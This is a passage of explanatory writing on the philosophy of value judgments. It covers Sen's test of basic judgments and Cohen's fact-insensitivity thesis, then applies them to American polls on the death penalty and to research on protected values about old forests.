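On Putnam's reading, Sen in effect argues that nobody can verify that any value judgment is basic. This is awkward for the positivists, who dismissed ethics because experience could not test it, but then relied on a claim about where argument must end that experience cannot verify. Experience can still count against the claim that a judgment is basic, since a single verdict that changed with the facts would do so, and logical positivists asked no more than this of a meaningful statement. Like a law of nature, the claim may be true and pass every test without anyone proving it. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen later argued that some principles must hold whatever the facts, though a proof that such principles exist would not show the priest whether his is one of them.

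Putnam's practical advice is that in any important disagreement about values, "we assume that facts are irrelevant at our peril". A defender of Robbins can accept this and give up the example of interest, but still keep the general point. Robbins wrote, as Scarantino notes, that economics cannot pronounce on "ultimate judgements of value", and that a "logical gulf" separates claims about what is from claims about what ought to be. Sen's reply does not close that gulf, because figures on ruined farmers count against lending at interest only for someone who already thinks that ruin matters. Robbins wanted economists to speak about ends too. He compared them to botanists, who may have opinions about the layout of gardens so long as they don't present them as botany, and he hoped that economists would think "long and widely" about ethics.

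The defender can also point out that two people may both hold non-basic judgments and still be unable to settle their dispute with facts. Suppose the priest would accept interest if fewer than 2 borrowers in 100 lost their homes, and the banker would turn against it if more than 30 did. They check the records and agree that the number is 10. A different number could have changed either man's mind, but this one gives neither a reason to change it. They now disagree only about how many lost homes are tolerable for the sake of the loans that help people, and Robbins might say that there is no room for argument about that.

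The defender would still have to rule out every other fact that might change the priest's or the banker's mind. The priest may not have asked how many of the ruined borrowers would have lost their homes without a loan, and the banker may not have asked how many of them understood what they were signing. If both men look into these questions and still disagree, the defender can say that they know of no more facts to argue about, but he can't say that nobody will find another.

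## Promise-keeping and whether some principles must hold whatever the facts

People who argue about lending at interest may always find another fact to argue about, but each needs some reason to think that the fact matters. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Facts and Principles* (2003) that such reasons must end in a principle that depends on no fact. He defined a principle as a general directive that tells people what they ought or ought not to do, and a fact as any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle (2009) quotes both definitions in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, which discusses the version of the argument in Cohen's 2008 book *Rescuing Justice and Equality*.

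Cohen's main example is promise-keeping. Suppose a woman believes that we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only if others keep theirs. A man can start building a house, for instance, because a supplier has promised him the bricks. The fact that projects depend on promises supports her principle only if she also believes that we ought to help people pursue their projects. She would go on believing this even if promises were useless, perhaps because suppliers always delivered on time without promising anything.

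The friend can then ask why we ought to help people pursue their projects. In Ronzoni and Valentini's *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, she answers that people can achieve happiness only if they can pursue their own projects. This is another fact, and it matters to her only because she believes that we ought to promote people's happiness. Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, gives a different answer: helping people with their projects shows respect for beings who can plan their own lives, and we ought to respect such beings. So two people may agree about promises and projects but have different underlying principles. If a psychologist convinced them that people are happier when somebody else plans their lives, only the one who cares about happiness would lose her reason for helping people with their projects.

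### Three premises and a conclusion

A principle is fact-sensitive if its justification depends on some fact, and fact-insensitive if it depends on none. Cohen argued that every fact-sensitive principle rests on a fact-insensitive one. Bertram (2003) set out his three premises in *Cohen on facts and principles*:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which the person would still accept if they came to reject the fact.
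3. The series of explanations comes to an end.

If a person holds any principle P because of a fact F, then by the first two premises she also holds a more ultimate principle P1 that does not depend on F. If P1 depends on no other fact, it is fact-insensitive. If it depends on a fact F1, the same premises lead to a further principle P2, and so on. By the third premise, this series ends. Its last principle cannot depend on a fact, because the first two premises would then imply another principle beyond it. Cohen expected people to reach this last principle quickly, in about five steps according to Kofman.

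Cohen argues only that anyone who supports principles with facts is committed to at least one principle that no fact supports. His argument does not show that any principle is true. He meant it to be acceptable both to people who believe in moral truths and to people who think, like Ayer, that moral statements express feelings.

Cohen did little to defend the second premise beyond challenging his opponents to find a counterexample. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, gives a better reason for it, taken from the political philosopher David Miller. The fact that selfishness makes it impossible to maximise happiness does not imply that selfish people should try to change. The missing premise must be a principle, such as "people should maximise happiness". Weaker arguments need a principle too. If selfishness is merely one of many things that can reduce happiness, that is a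 reason to fight it only if people should promote happiness.

Johannsen's defence makes the second premise hard to deny for anyone who accepts Robbins's "logical gulf" between what is and what ought to be, but it differs slightly from Cohen's own. In a passage that Bertram quotes, Cohen said he was asking why a fact supports a principle, not what makes an inference valid. He claimed that a satisfactory explanation of that support will always include another principle.

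Ypi (2012) objected that Cohen's premises lead to an infinite regress. Cohen defended the first premise by saying that there is always an explanation of why anything supports what it supports. The principle of helping people with their projects supports keeping promises, so that support needs an explanation too. If that explanation must be another principle, whose own support must be explained by yet another, the series never ends. Johannsen replies that a fact can explain why the principle supports keeping promises, namely that people's projects depend on promises. The principle explains why this fact matters, and the fact connects the principle to promises, so nothing further is needed.

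### Does Cohen contradict Sen?

Cohen says that fact-insensitive principles exist, and Sen says that nobody can demonstrate that a value judgment is basic. Both claims could be true, but Cohen apparently saw some disagreement, since a commenter on Bertram's post mentions a footnote in which Cohen rejects the position of Sen's 1967 paper.

Cohen's claim is about what justifies a principle, and Sen's is about what would make a person revise it. These usually go together, but not always. Suppose a man's only reason for keeping promises is that people's projects depend on them. He learns that they don't and can think of no other reason, but he still insists that everyone must keep their promises. If no fact would change his mind, his judgment is basic in Sen's sense, even though the only justification he ever had for it depended on a fact.

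Conversely, a principle can be non-basic even if no fact was ever the reason for holding it. A woman believes that we ought to promote happiness, but she does not base this belief on any fact. She then learns that some people are happiest when they humiliate others, and decides that this kind of happiness is not worth promoting. Her principle was non-basic because a fact made her revise it.

Cohen could reply that she had misunderstood her own principle. Perhaps she had always believed that we should promote only happiness that does not come from cruelty, and hearing about cruel people made her notice this. His thesis applies only to someone who has "a clear grasp" of what her principles are and why she holds them. If her grasp were perfect, she would have allowed for every such case in advance, and her ultimate principles would be basic in Sen's sense too. But as Sen pointed out, nobody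 has considered every conceivable case.

The proviso about a clear grasp also helps defend the third premise. Cohen found it implausible that anyone's principles form an endless series. He added that a person who had to keep giving reasons forever would not know why she held the principle she started with. She would therefore lack a clear grasp and could not be a counterexample. But the proviso also means that the thesis applies to fewer people. It does not cover the retired shopkeeper who could not list all his reasons for the rule about the money supply, and perhaps most people are in his position with most of their principles.

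Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, reads the proviso more generously, so that the thesis also covers people with unstated reasons that an interviewer could bring to light. It excludes only people who have no reasons or infinitely many, so it would probably cover the shopkeeper after all. But Cohen also claimed that his conclusion holds for true principles, if there are any, as well as for people's beliefs. The proviso doesn't help there, because a principle could be true without anyone clearly grasping it. Cohen then has to rely on the implausibility of an endless series.

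Even if the series of reasons must end, the argument does not show where. A visitor to a village can be sure that it has an oldest inhabitant without knowing anybody's age. Similarly, the friend who asks about promises may be sure that the woman's reasons end in a fact-insensitive principle, but he still can't tell whether "promote people's happiness" is that principle or just the last answer she has thought of.

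### Turning a judgment into a conditional

We can find judgments that do not depend on a given fact more quickly by making the fact a condition. If a judgment J depends on a fact F, the judgment "if F, then J" does not. The woman who calls a rise in national income an improvement because she thinks the poor have gained also accepts "if the poor have gained, the situation is better". When she learns that the poor have lost, she gives up her judgment about the rise but still accepts the conditional.

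However, the conditional must mention every fact that matters to her, or a new fact could overturn it. She might withdraw even "if the poor have gained, the situation is better" on learning that the money came from plundering a neighbouring country. She could add "and nobody was plundered", but another fact might then overturn the longer version. She cannot know when she has included everything relevant. So it is easy to show that no fact would overturn some judgments, but this does not help her to state one.

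Kofman objects that such conditionals are trivial. If a woman says that a fact is her reason for a principle, we already know that she accepts the principle if the fact holds. Repeating this as a conditional adds nothing, so it cannot explain why the fact is a reason. Suppose George ought to visit his mother in hospital. It follows that anyone exactly like George, in exactly his situation, ought to visit their mother, but this doesn't explain why George should go. An explanation would have to mention what matters about his relationship with his mother, her illness and his ability to comfort her.

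Kofman accepts that some of Cohen's examples explain something, because they move to a more general principle. Someone who says that we should turn off the lights in an empty room can explain this by saying that waste is wrong. But Kofman argues that once a person has described the relevant facts as generally as possible, Cohen can only restate them as conditions or retreat to a platitude that leaves them out, and that neither explains anything.

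This is harder to avoid with realistic principles. People need not keep promises they made under threat or because someone deceived them, and should not keep a promise if doing so would cause serious harm. Once the principle about promises includes all its exceptions, it contains a long list of conditions, and the fact-insensitive version has to repeat that list after the word "if".

Kofman's objection also threatens Cohen's case against his main target, the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, and he defended this principle partly with facts about people and economies. Cohen replied that a fundamental principle of justice could not depend on such facts. According to Kofman, Rawls need only say, "if the conditions of human life are like this, distribute goods in this way". That principle is fact-insensitive, and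 Rawls can accept it without giving up any of his view.

The best reply is to concede that bare conditionals explain nothing, but point out that Cohen's second premise requires a principle that does explain. We can tell the two apart by supposing that the fact is false. "If people's projects depend on promises, keep your promises" gives no guidance in a world where projects don't depend on promises. "Help people pursue their projects" still does, because people there can lend each other tools or teach each other trades.

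Johannsen discusses a case in which this could make a practical difference. Two egalitarians want to redistribute income to people with fewer natural talents, and both assume that governments cannot change the talents themselves. Anna thinks unequal talent is unfair in itself, while Ben objects only to its effect on incomes. Despite this difference in principle, they agree on every policy that is currently possible, and both accept the conditional "if governments cannot change people's talents, they should redistribute income". If genetic technology could improve people's talents, the conditional would no longer apply. Anna would then have a reason to offer the technology to the less talented first, but Ben might think that redistributing income was enough.

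This shows that some of the principles behind people's judgments are more than restatements of those judgments, but not that the last principle always is. Kofman thinks that anyone who defends equality or happiness as an ultimate principle must talk about human needs and abilities. For example, someone might say we should treat people as equals because they can all plan their own lives. Kofman finds it unhelpful to ask whether the fact or the value is more fundamental here. Sen's question is easier to answer, at least in part, because an interviewer can ask whether the person would still demand equal treatment for people who could not plan their lives.

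### Facts inside a principle

Some of this dispute arises because a principle can involve facts in two ways. Pogge, in *Cohen to the Rescue*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions in its content from facts that must hold for the principle to apply at all. "Do not hurt any creature that can feel pain" mentions a fact about creatures, but someone could accept it even if no such creatures existed and it forbade nothing. "Do not hit dogs" does not mention pain, but a person may hold it only because she believes that dogs feel pain, and she would drop it if she learned that they do not.

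Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles that mention facts in their content. If so, a principle can hold whatever the facts are and still require different actions in different circumstances. This makes Cohen's thesis more plausible but also narrows his disagreement with Rawls, because Rawls can put the facts he relies on into the content of his principles.

Wording affects Sen's distinction in a similar way. The earlier judgment about sunscreen was non-basic for someone who would drop it because of the price. If that person adds "if I can easily afford it", they can keep the judgment even after learning that the price is high, although they would behave exactly as before. Someone whose judgments seem immune to facts may therefore only have stated them more carefully than other people do, so comparing two people's values by counting their seemingly basic judgments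 would be misleading.

### Must the last principle be about how to act?

Ronzoni and Valentini accept that a series of reasons ends in a fact-insensitive principle, but deny that this principle must tell people how to act. They defend constructivism, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them, not because they match independent moral truths. Rawls's procedure, the "original position", selects the principles people would choose for their society if they knew general facts about it but not their own place in it.

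Suppose a constructivist says that we ought to act on the principles that such a procedure selects, because this is the best way to justify principles without assuming that independent moral truths exist. She thinks we ought not to assume that they exist because nobody has compelling proof either way. This relies on a more general principle, that theorists should not start from assumptions that go beyond what they can plausibly claim to know. That principle depends on no fact, but it applies to physics as much as to ethics and does not directly tell anyone how to act.

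Cohen had considered this reply and objected that the original position is designed to treat people as free and equal, which is already a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini answer with an example of three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and the third wants equality. None can prove the others wrong. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that it would be irrational for any of them to impose their view, since the others might be right, so the three need rules they could all accept. On this view, people count as equals because a rule is justified only if all of them could accept it, and no moral ideal of equality is needed.

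This argument moves too quickly from "I cannot prove that I am right" to "I need your agreement". The champion of ginger-haired people could admit that he has no proof and impose his view anyway because he is the strongest. He would be treating the others badly, but it is less clear that he would be reasoning badly. Condemning him seems to require a principle about how to treat people, as Cohen thought. Ronzoni and Valentini acknowledge that they only sketch how a principle about theorising could produce principles about action.

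### What an ultimate principle can justify

A complete series of reasons for a view may still fail to justify it. Johannsen describes Robert Jubb's example of someone who believes that everyone who is evil should be killed and that everyone under six feet tall is evil. These beliefs explain why the person thinks everyone under six feet should be killed, but they give no one a good reason to agree. Johannsen concedes that finding a fact-insensitive principle is not enough to justify the principles that rest on it, but he maintains that it is necessary, because facts about height could not support the conclusion on their own. Cohen's argument is therefore more useful for understanding how a person's principles are structured than for judging whether they are true.

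It is also unclear how anyone could justify an ultimate principle. Mandle points out that facts cannot justify one, and that if another principle did, the first would not be ultimate. An ultimate principle must then either justify itself or have no justification. Mandle prefers Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. He adds that people are most confident in their judgments about cases that assume familiar facts. Cohen himself found it "bewildering" to say which principles would suit beings who were like us but normally lived for only twenty-four hours.

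The philosopher Tom Hurka, in a comment on Mandle's post, replied that Mandle had confused explanation with evidence. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we know about gravity because we have seen things fall. Similarly, moral equality might explain why slavery is wrong, even if someone came to believe in equality because she was already sure slavery was wrong. On Hurka's account, Cohen can accept that particular judgments are evidence for principles, and a new case could lead someone to revise a principle that no fact had ever justified.

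Johannsen discusses Cohen's use of slavery to distinguish two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that a utilitarian society might someday have to introduce slavery. This objection fails if someone can show that slavery would never maximise happiness. The second is that greater happiness would not be a good reason for slavery even if slavery did produce it, so evidence about the effects of slavery cannot answer this objection.

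Johannsen concludes that people who defend a fact-insensitive principle cannot dismiss an imaginary counterexample as unrealistic, because they claim the principle holds whatever the facts. A utilitarian could respond by treating maximising happiness as one of several fundamental principles. Fairness could then rule out slavery even if slavery maximised happiness, but the utilitarian would no longer be claiming that only happiness matters.

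Hall (2013) argues in *Political realism and fact-sensitivity* that the political principles we are prepared to endorse still depend on factual judgments about how they apply. A woman might support strict equality of income until she learns that it would leave everyone poorer. Cohen would say that she has rejected a "rule of regulation", a rule that a society adopts for its effects, and may still think that justice requires equality. Both descriptions may be correct, so a pollster who records only that she opposes equal incomes will not know whether she has rejected equality as an ideal or only as a policy.

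### What stays the same when the facts change

Sen returned to judgments that still hold when the facts change in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), which appeared in Spanish as *Nuevo examen de la desigualdad* (Sen, 1995). In the preface, he argues that nearly every ethical theory of how to organise society demands equality of something, such as income, welfare or liberty. He proposes to classify these theories by the equality their supporters would preserve if the facts changed. A libertarian who wants equal liberties need not object if they also happen to produce equal incomes. But if circumstances change and equal liberties lead to unequal incomes, the libertarian will keep the equal liberties and let incomes differ.

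The American philosopher Willard Quine suggested that Sen compare this classification with the German mathematician Felix Klein's work on geometry. Klein classified geometries by which properties of a figure stay the same under a given group of transformations. For example, sliding or turning a square preserves its lengths and angles. Enlarging it changes its lengths but not its angles. Slanting it into a parallelogram changes its angles too, but its opposite sides remain parallel.

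| Transformations allowed | Lengths | Angles | Parallel sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding and turning | stay the same | stay the same | stay parallel |
| Those and enlarging | may change | stay the same | stay parallel |
| Those and slanting | may change | may change | stay parallel |

Sen thought the similarities were important but did not explore them in the book. They suggest a useful refinement of his 1967 distinction. In geometry, a property is invariant only under a particular group of transformations, and a larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged. Likewise, the libertarian might insist on equal liberties under any change in the economy, but give them up if people could no longer make choices. An interviewer could therefore ask which group of changes a judgment survives, as well as whether it is basic. A value that survives every realistic economic change matters a great deal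 in an argument about economic policy, even if a more far-fetched change would overturn it.

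## What supporters of the death penalty would think if it did not deter

Sen proposed testing a value judgment by asking what the person would think if the facts were different, and American pollsters have asked supporters of the death penalty this question. Supporters often say that the penalty deters murder, meaning that fear of execution stops some people from killing. Most experts reject this factual belief. Radelet and Akers (1996), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, surveyed 67 current and former presidents of criminological societies, and about 84% thought that the death penalty did not lower the murder rate.

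### The answers and two ways of reading them

In 1986 Gallup asked Americans whether they would support the death penalty if "new evidence proved" that it did not deter murder. Support fell from 70% to 51%. In 1991 Gallup asked supporters to "suppose new evidence showed" that the penalty neither deterred murder nor lowered the murder rate, and support fell from 76% to 52%. In both years, about three supporters in ten said they would no longer support the penalty. If they were right about themselves, their judgments were non-basic. The answers of the other seven show only that this particular fact would not change their judgments, which could still be non-basic if some other fact would.

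Radelet and Akers took these figures as evidence that belief in deterrence is a major reason for supporting the death penalty. Ellsworth and Ross (1983) had come close to the opposite conclusion in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*. They surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Respondents generally said that their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. This is a demanding position for an opponent, who would have to oppose executions even if each one prevented eight murders. The economist Isaac Ehrlich had estimated that number in 1975, though other scholars strongly criticised his estimate.

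These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the question tests a judgment only if answering it requires the person to give up a belief. A supporter who already thinks that executions deter nobody can say "I would still favour it" without supposing anything new. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998) reports that 51% of Americans believed in deterrence in 1991, while 76% supported the death penalty, so at least 25% supported it without that belief. If the 24% who abandoned their support all believed in deterrence, then at least nearly half of the supporters who held that belief changed their verdict. So deterrence mattered a great deal to the people who believed in it, even though most supporters kept their view.

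The Californians' beliefs are harder to determine because their answers seem to conflict. Radelet and Akers report that 46% of them thought abolishing the death penalty would not significantly affect a state's murder rate and 32.6% had no idea, so at most 21% thought it would. But only 37% rejected the claim that states with the death penalty had had lower murder rates than their neighbours, and 6% had no idea. And 82% of supporters agreed that "we need capital punishment to show criminals that we really mean business". Perhaps many of them were expressing anger at crime rather than predicting the number of murders, in which case they may have had no firm belief about deterrence to change.

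Gallup's wording also lets supporters doubt the evidence instead of supposing it is true. A supporter who hears "suppose new evidence showed" may picture a study by people he distrusts and decide that it would not convince him. The interviewer then learns how he would treat the study, but not what he would think of the death penalty if he believed that executions deterred nobody.

### The reasons people give

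Gross reports that when pollsters asked supporters for their reasons in 1991, half said "a life for a life", 19% wanted to stop murderers from killing again, and only 13% mentioned deterrence. Yet 32% of supporters that year did not stand by their view when Gallup asked them to suppose that the penalty did not deter. So more than twice as many supporters seem to have relied on deterrence as mentioned it.

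Some supporters may have named only their strongest reason. But a person can also need two reasons together. Suppose a man believes that murderers deserve to die, but that the state should kill them only if this saves innocent lives. When asked for his reason, he truthfully says "a life for a life". When asked to suppose that executions save nobody, he withdraws his support, because desert alone was never enough for him. By contrast, the retired shopkeeper's judgment about the money supply was overdetermined, since any one of his reasons was enough.

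Answers are also misleading when researchers offer people a list of reasons. Ellsworth and Ross found that respondents tended to endorse every reason on their own side. They inferred that people's attitude to the death penalty does not come from a set of reasoned beliefs, and may instead be an emotional reflection of their "ideological self-image". Gross similarly writes that Americans say "I'm for the death penalty" in the same way that they say "I'm a Red Sox fan".

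Ellsworth and Ross may be right, but someone who really held their view for five reasons would also tick all five. To find out whether respondents hold their view for those reasons or are expressing loyalty to a side, an interviewer would have to ask what they would think if all five were false. Respondents who hold it for those reasons should change their minds, while those expressing loyalty would probably look for another reason.

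Politicians' reasons can be just as hard to interpret. In November 2026 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, announced that he would commute more than 500 death sentences. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) quotes a letter in which Newsom wrote that "state-sanctioned killing is incompatible with California's values", which sounds like an objection to all executions. But he also wrote that "we cannot execute people in our imperfect legal system", so it is unclear whether he would still object if courts never made mistakes.

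### A fact that matters more

Supporters seem more troubled by mistaken convictions than by a lack of deterrence. In a December 2003 Harris poll, described in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Americans More Skeptical of Any Deterrent Effect of Death Penalty*, 69% of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 37% said they would still support it if they thought courts were convicting "quite a substantial number" of innocent people of murder. Gallup found in 1991 that support would drop to 53% if murderers could instead be imprisoned for life without parole. Radelet and Akers note that respondents often wrongly assume that a murderer who is not executed will be free after a few years.

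| What people supposed | Poll | Support before | Support after | Share of supporters remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrent effect | Gallup, 1986 | 70% | 51% | 73% |
| No deterrent effect | Gallup, 1991 | 76% | 52% | 68% |
| Life without parole available | Gallup, 1991 | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Many innocent people convicted | Harris, 2003 | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The comparison is rough, because the polls were up to 17 years apart and worded their questions differently. But there is good reason to expect the difference, since supporters who stop believing in deterrence lose one argument for executions and may have others. Learning that many of the condemned are innocent gives supporters a new argument against executions. It also weakens the most popular argument for executions, "a life for a life", which justifies killing a prisoner only if the prisoner took a life.

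Support for the death penalty as retribution can also be non-basic. Radelet and Akers say that no empirical research can establish whether the argument from desert is correct, and that is true of the principle that murderers deserve to die. But anyone who applies the principle to actual prisoners also has to believe that the courts convicted the right people, and research can show how often they did not.

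The polls don't show how many people would keep their view if several of these facts held at once. In 1991, 24% of Americans would have stopped supporting the death penalty if it did not deter, and 23% would have if life without parole were available. If everyone in the second group was also in the first, 52% might still have supported it when both were true. If the groups did not overlap, at most 29% would have. Support could have been lower still, because some people might keep their view after learning either fact alone but change it after learning both.

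### What happened when people stopped believing in deterrence

Most Americans later came to believe what Gallup had asked them to imagine, that the death penalty does not deter. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Gallup Poll Results*, 61% thought it an effective deterrent in 1986, but by 2004 62% thought that it did not deter. Over the same period, support for the death penalty fell only slightly, from 70% to an average of 68% in the two 2004 polls that Carroll reports in *Americans and the Death Penalty*, after reaching a record 80% in 1994. Gross had already noted in 1998 that changes in belief had "no obvious relationship" to changes in support.

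People's answers in 1986 implied that support for the death penalty would fall by 19 points if everyone who believed in deterrence stopped doing so. By 2004 belief in deterrence had fallen by at least 23 points from 61%, or a little over a third. A proportional fall in support would have been about 7 points, to 63%. Actual support was 5 points higher, but fear of crime or a change in the alternatives to execution could easily account for that, so the gap is weak evidence that people had been wrong about themselves in 1986.

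Support has fallen much further since. Gallup found 60% in favor in 2013 and 49% in October 2026, when 45% were opposed. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first reading below 50% since 1971. Loss of belief in deterrence probably doesn't explain most of this fall, since much of that loss came earlier. The Miami Herald's *Six reasons why support for capital punishment is evaporating* considers other explanations, including falling crime rates and the discovery of wrongful convictions. In a 2007 survey of people who had turned against the death penalty, 62% said that evidence about innocent people had influenced them most. This fits the Harris result, though the reasons people give for having changed their minds may be no more reliable than their other stated reasons.

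Between 1991 and 2003, opposition to the death penalty grew from 18% to 28% of Americans. The share of opponents who cited wrongful convictions as their reason rose from 11% to 25%, so this group grew from about 2% to 7% of all Americans. The group who said that it was wrong to take a life also grew, from about 7% to 13% of all Americans. These answers don't show how many of the new opponents had learned a fact and how many had changed their values, because someone might turn against executions after reading about an innocent man on death row and then tell a pollster that killing is wrong.

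The latest figure is also hard to interpret. Gallup began interviewing the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. Miller quotes campaigners who attribute the low support to failed executions, but support was only three points lower than a year earlier, a change that could be due to chance in a sample of 1,200.

Even a perfectly accurate trend in support for the death penalty would not show whether any particular person had applied their old values to new beliefs. Suppose 10 people in every 100 stop supporting the death penalty because they no longer think it deters, while another 10 start supporting it because they have become afraid of crime. Total support stays the same, although a fifth of the public has changed its mind. Total support can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them in the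 polls.

### Telling people more about the death penalty

Abraham Bonowitz, who directs the campaign group Death Penalty Action, told Miller that "the more you know about capital punishment, the less you like it". The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar claim in 1972, that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more, except perhaps those who wanted retribution for its own sake. Researchers call this the Marshall hypothesis. An experiment, unlike a trend, can test it by giving information to some people and not to others.

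Gross describes a 1994 experiment by the Survey Research Center at Berkeley that found no effect of arguments on support for the death penalty. Before asking for people's opinions, interviewers read half of them an argument in favour, that justice requires "an eye for an eye". They also read an argument against, that courts impose the death penalty in a way that discriminates against minorities and poor people, to half of them, chosen independently of the first half. Support was 82% among those who heard neither argument, 81% for those who heard only the argument in favour, 79% for those who heard only the argument against, and 78% for those who heard both. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

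This is weak evidence against Marshall, because people learn very little from a single sentence. Most respondents had probably heard both arguments before, and those who heard about discrimination did not have to believe it. Longer treatments have had more effect. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar found in 1976 that support fell among people who read about the penalty's practical effects. Robert Bohm and colleagues found that students became less supportive during a university course on the death penalty, but that two or three years later their opinions had largely returned to where they started. Perhaps the students had forgotten the facts and went back to their old verdicts without changing their values. Or perhaps they had only told their teacher what they thought he wanted to hear.

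New information may also fail to change what people believe. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one showing that it deterred murder and one showing that it did not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both said afterwards that they held their original views more strongly. A supporter who reacts this way still believes that executions deter, so his reaction does not show that he would favour them if they did not.

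Experiments like the one at Berkeley also compare averages. If an argument persuades 5 people in 100 to oppose the death penalty and annoys another 5 into supporting it, the average stays the same. To test whether a supporter was right about what they would think if the death penalty did not deter, a researcher has to follow that person. The researcher must first confirm that the information changed the person's belief about deterrence, then check whether they still support the death penalty.

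### Is "it is not barbarous" a factual correction?

Deterrence and wrongful convictions are clearly matters of fact, but the words people use about executions are often harder to classify. Miller reports that Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital, which her lawyers believe pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. Commenting on the poll that followed, a researcher at Amnesty International called the death penalty "cruel, inhuman and degrading". Where the drug went is a question of fact, but "cruel" is a thick term, like "poverty" in Mongin's example, because it both describes what happened to Pike and condemns it.

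Sen drew a similar contrast in 1967, using the death penalty as his example. Putnam explains that someone who says "capital punishment should be abolished" may only be agreeing to the imperative "Let us abolish capital punishment". Someone who says "capital punishment is barbarous" agrees to the same imperative but also says that the practice has features people usually associate with barbarity. Sen was following Hare, who held that such words have both a descriptive and a prescriptive meaning. If the two meanings can be separated, Sen's test is easy to apply. The interviewer asks a woman who calls executions barbarous whether she would still oppose them if they lacked those features.

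Putnam argues that nobody can make this separation. If "barbarous" simply meant "having the features that people usually associate with barbarity", a reformer could not sensibly say that most people had failed to notice how barbarous executions were, yet reformers do say this and we understand them. Putnam thinks that people can discover they have been misapplying a word, and that with words like "barbarous" the discovery may take ethical insight. A logical positivist might reply that the word instead changed its meaning when most Europeans came to regard executions as barbarous.

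Putnam makes the same point about "cruel". In his view, we can only say what cruel acts have in common by using the word "cruel" or a synonym. The description "causing deep suffering" is not equivalent, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without usually being cruel, and a man who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent is cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. To learn to apply the word to new cases, a person must be able to see things, at least in imagination, from the point of view of someone who condemns cruelty.

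Hare answered that we do not have to use the word "cruel", since we can say that someone was made to suffer deeply and add that there was nothing wrong with it. He also thought people could accept a thick term's description of an act without condemning the act. In one of his examples, a boy spits in a classmate's face and the classmate hits him. The teacher says that the spitting was rude, and the boy who did the hitting later tells the other, with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Putnam replies that the boy may have meant that rudeness is bad but sometimes deserved. People have a reason to say that rudeness is sometimes right only because calling an act rude normally counts against it, whereas nobody bothers to say that going to a restaurant is sometimes right.

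Hare is right that people who disagree about whether an execution was cruel can still agree on how long it took and what the prisoner felt. Putnam can accept this and still claim that no list of such facts means the same as "cruel". New cases support him. Miller, for example, mentions a proposal to livestream an execution. The broadcast might cause the prisoner no physical pain, but many people would think it made the execution more barbarous. Someone who had learned to use "barbarous" only for painful punishments would not understand why.

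Some changes of mind are hard to classify. Suppose a woman opposes the death penalty because she thinks it barbarous. A doctor convinces her that prisoners lose consciousness within seconds, and she says, "Then it isn't barbarous after all." The doctor has corrected a factual belief, and her values may not have changed. Now suppose a lawyer persuades her instead. The lawyer accepts all her beliefs about what happens in the execution chamber, but argues that an execution after a fair trial isn't barbarous because only lawless killing is. She agrees and drops her opposition. The lawyer may have shown her that she was misusing the word, or she may now care less about what the state does to prisoners. If Putnam is right, there may be no purely factual description of barbarity to check her use of the word against.

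An interviewer can avoid part of the problem by asking about plainer facts. For example, the interviewer could ask someone who calls executions barbarous whether she would still object if the prisoner felt nothing. Asking her to suppose that executions were not barbarous would reveal much less. If she said she would then support them, she might be imagining a painless execution, or she might only mean that she would stop objecting if there were nothing to object to.

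## Whether absolute objections to felling old forests survive counterexamples

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, the psychologists Baron and Leshner (2000) questioned people who had said that certain acts, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. While Gallup had given supporters of the death penalty a specific fact to imagine, Baron and Leshner asked their participants to come up with a benefit that would justify the act.

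### Protected values and basic judgments

A protected value is one that its holder will not trade for any benefit, however large, even if the loss is small. Someone with a protected value for old forests would refuse to fell one even to cure malaria. Protected values cause problems for governments that ask citizens how much a forest is worth to them. If 999 people would each pay $50 to save a forest and one person says that no sum could make up for losing it, the average value is infinite, so that one person's answer determines the result.

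A value is protected if the person who holds it won't trade it off for any benefit, and a judgment is basic if no change in factual beliefs would alter it. A man may refuse to let anyone fell the wood behind his house, whatever the benefit, because he believes it is a thousand years old, but drop his objection when a botanist shows him that a paper company planted it in 1960. His value was protected even though his judgment was non-basic. A dentist who counts pain against an action whatever else he believes, but still drills because the treatment is worth the pain, makes a basic judgment without having a protected value.

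How much good an act would do is a question of fact, so a woman who objects to felling old forests "no matter how great the benefits" is claiming that no discovery about the benefits would change her verdict. If she names a benefit that would justify felling, her judgment is non-basic. Her values need not have changed, because she may only have been wrong about how she would judge felling if it had that benefit. If she can't name one, another kind of fact, such as the age of the trees, might still change her mind.

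### Asking people for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute answers were careless generalisations, like agreeing that all apples are red before thinking of a green one. An earlier survey had found that 89% of Americans believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. Those answers may not conflict, since someone can believe in free speech without thinking everyone has a right to be on television. Baron and Leshner avoided this problem by asking people to supply their own exceptions.

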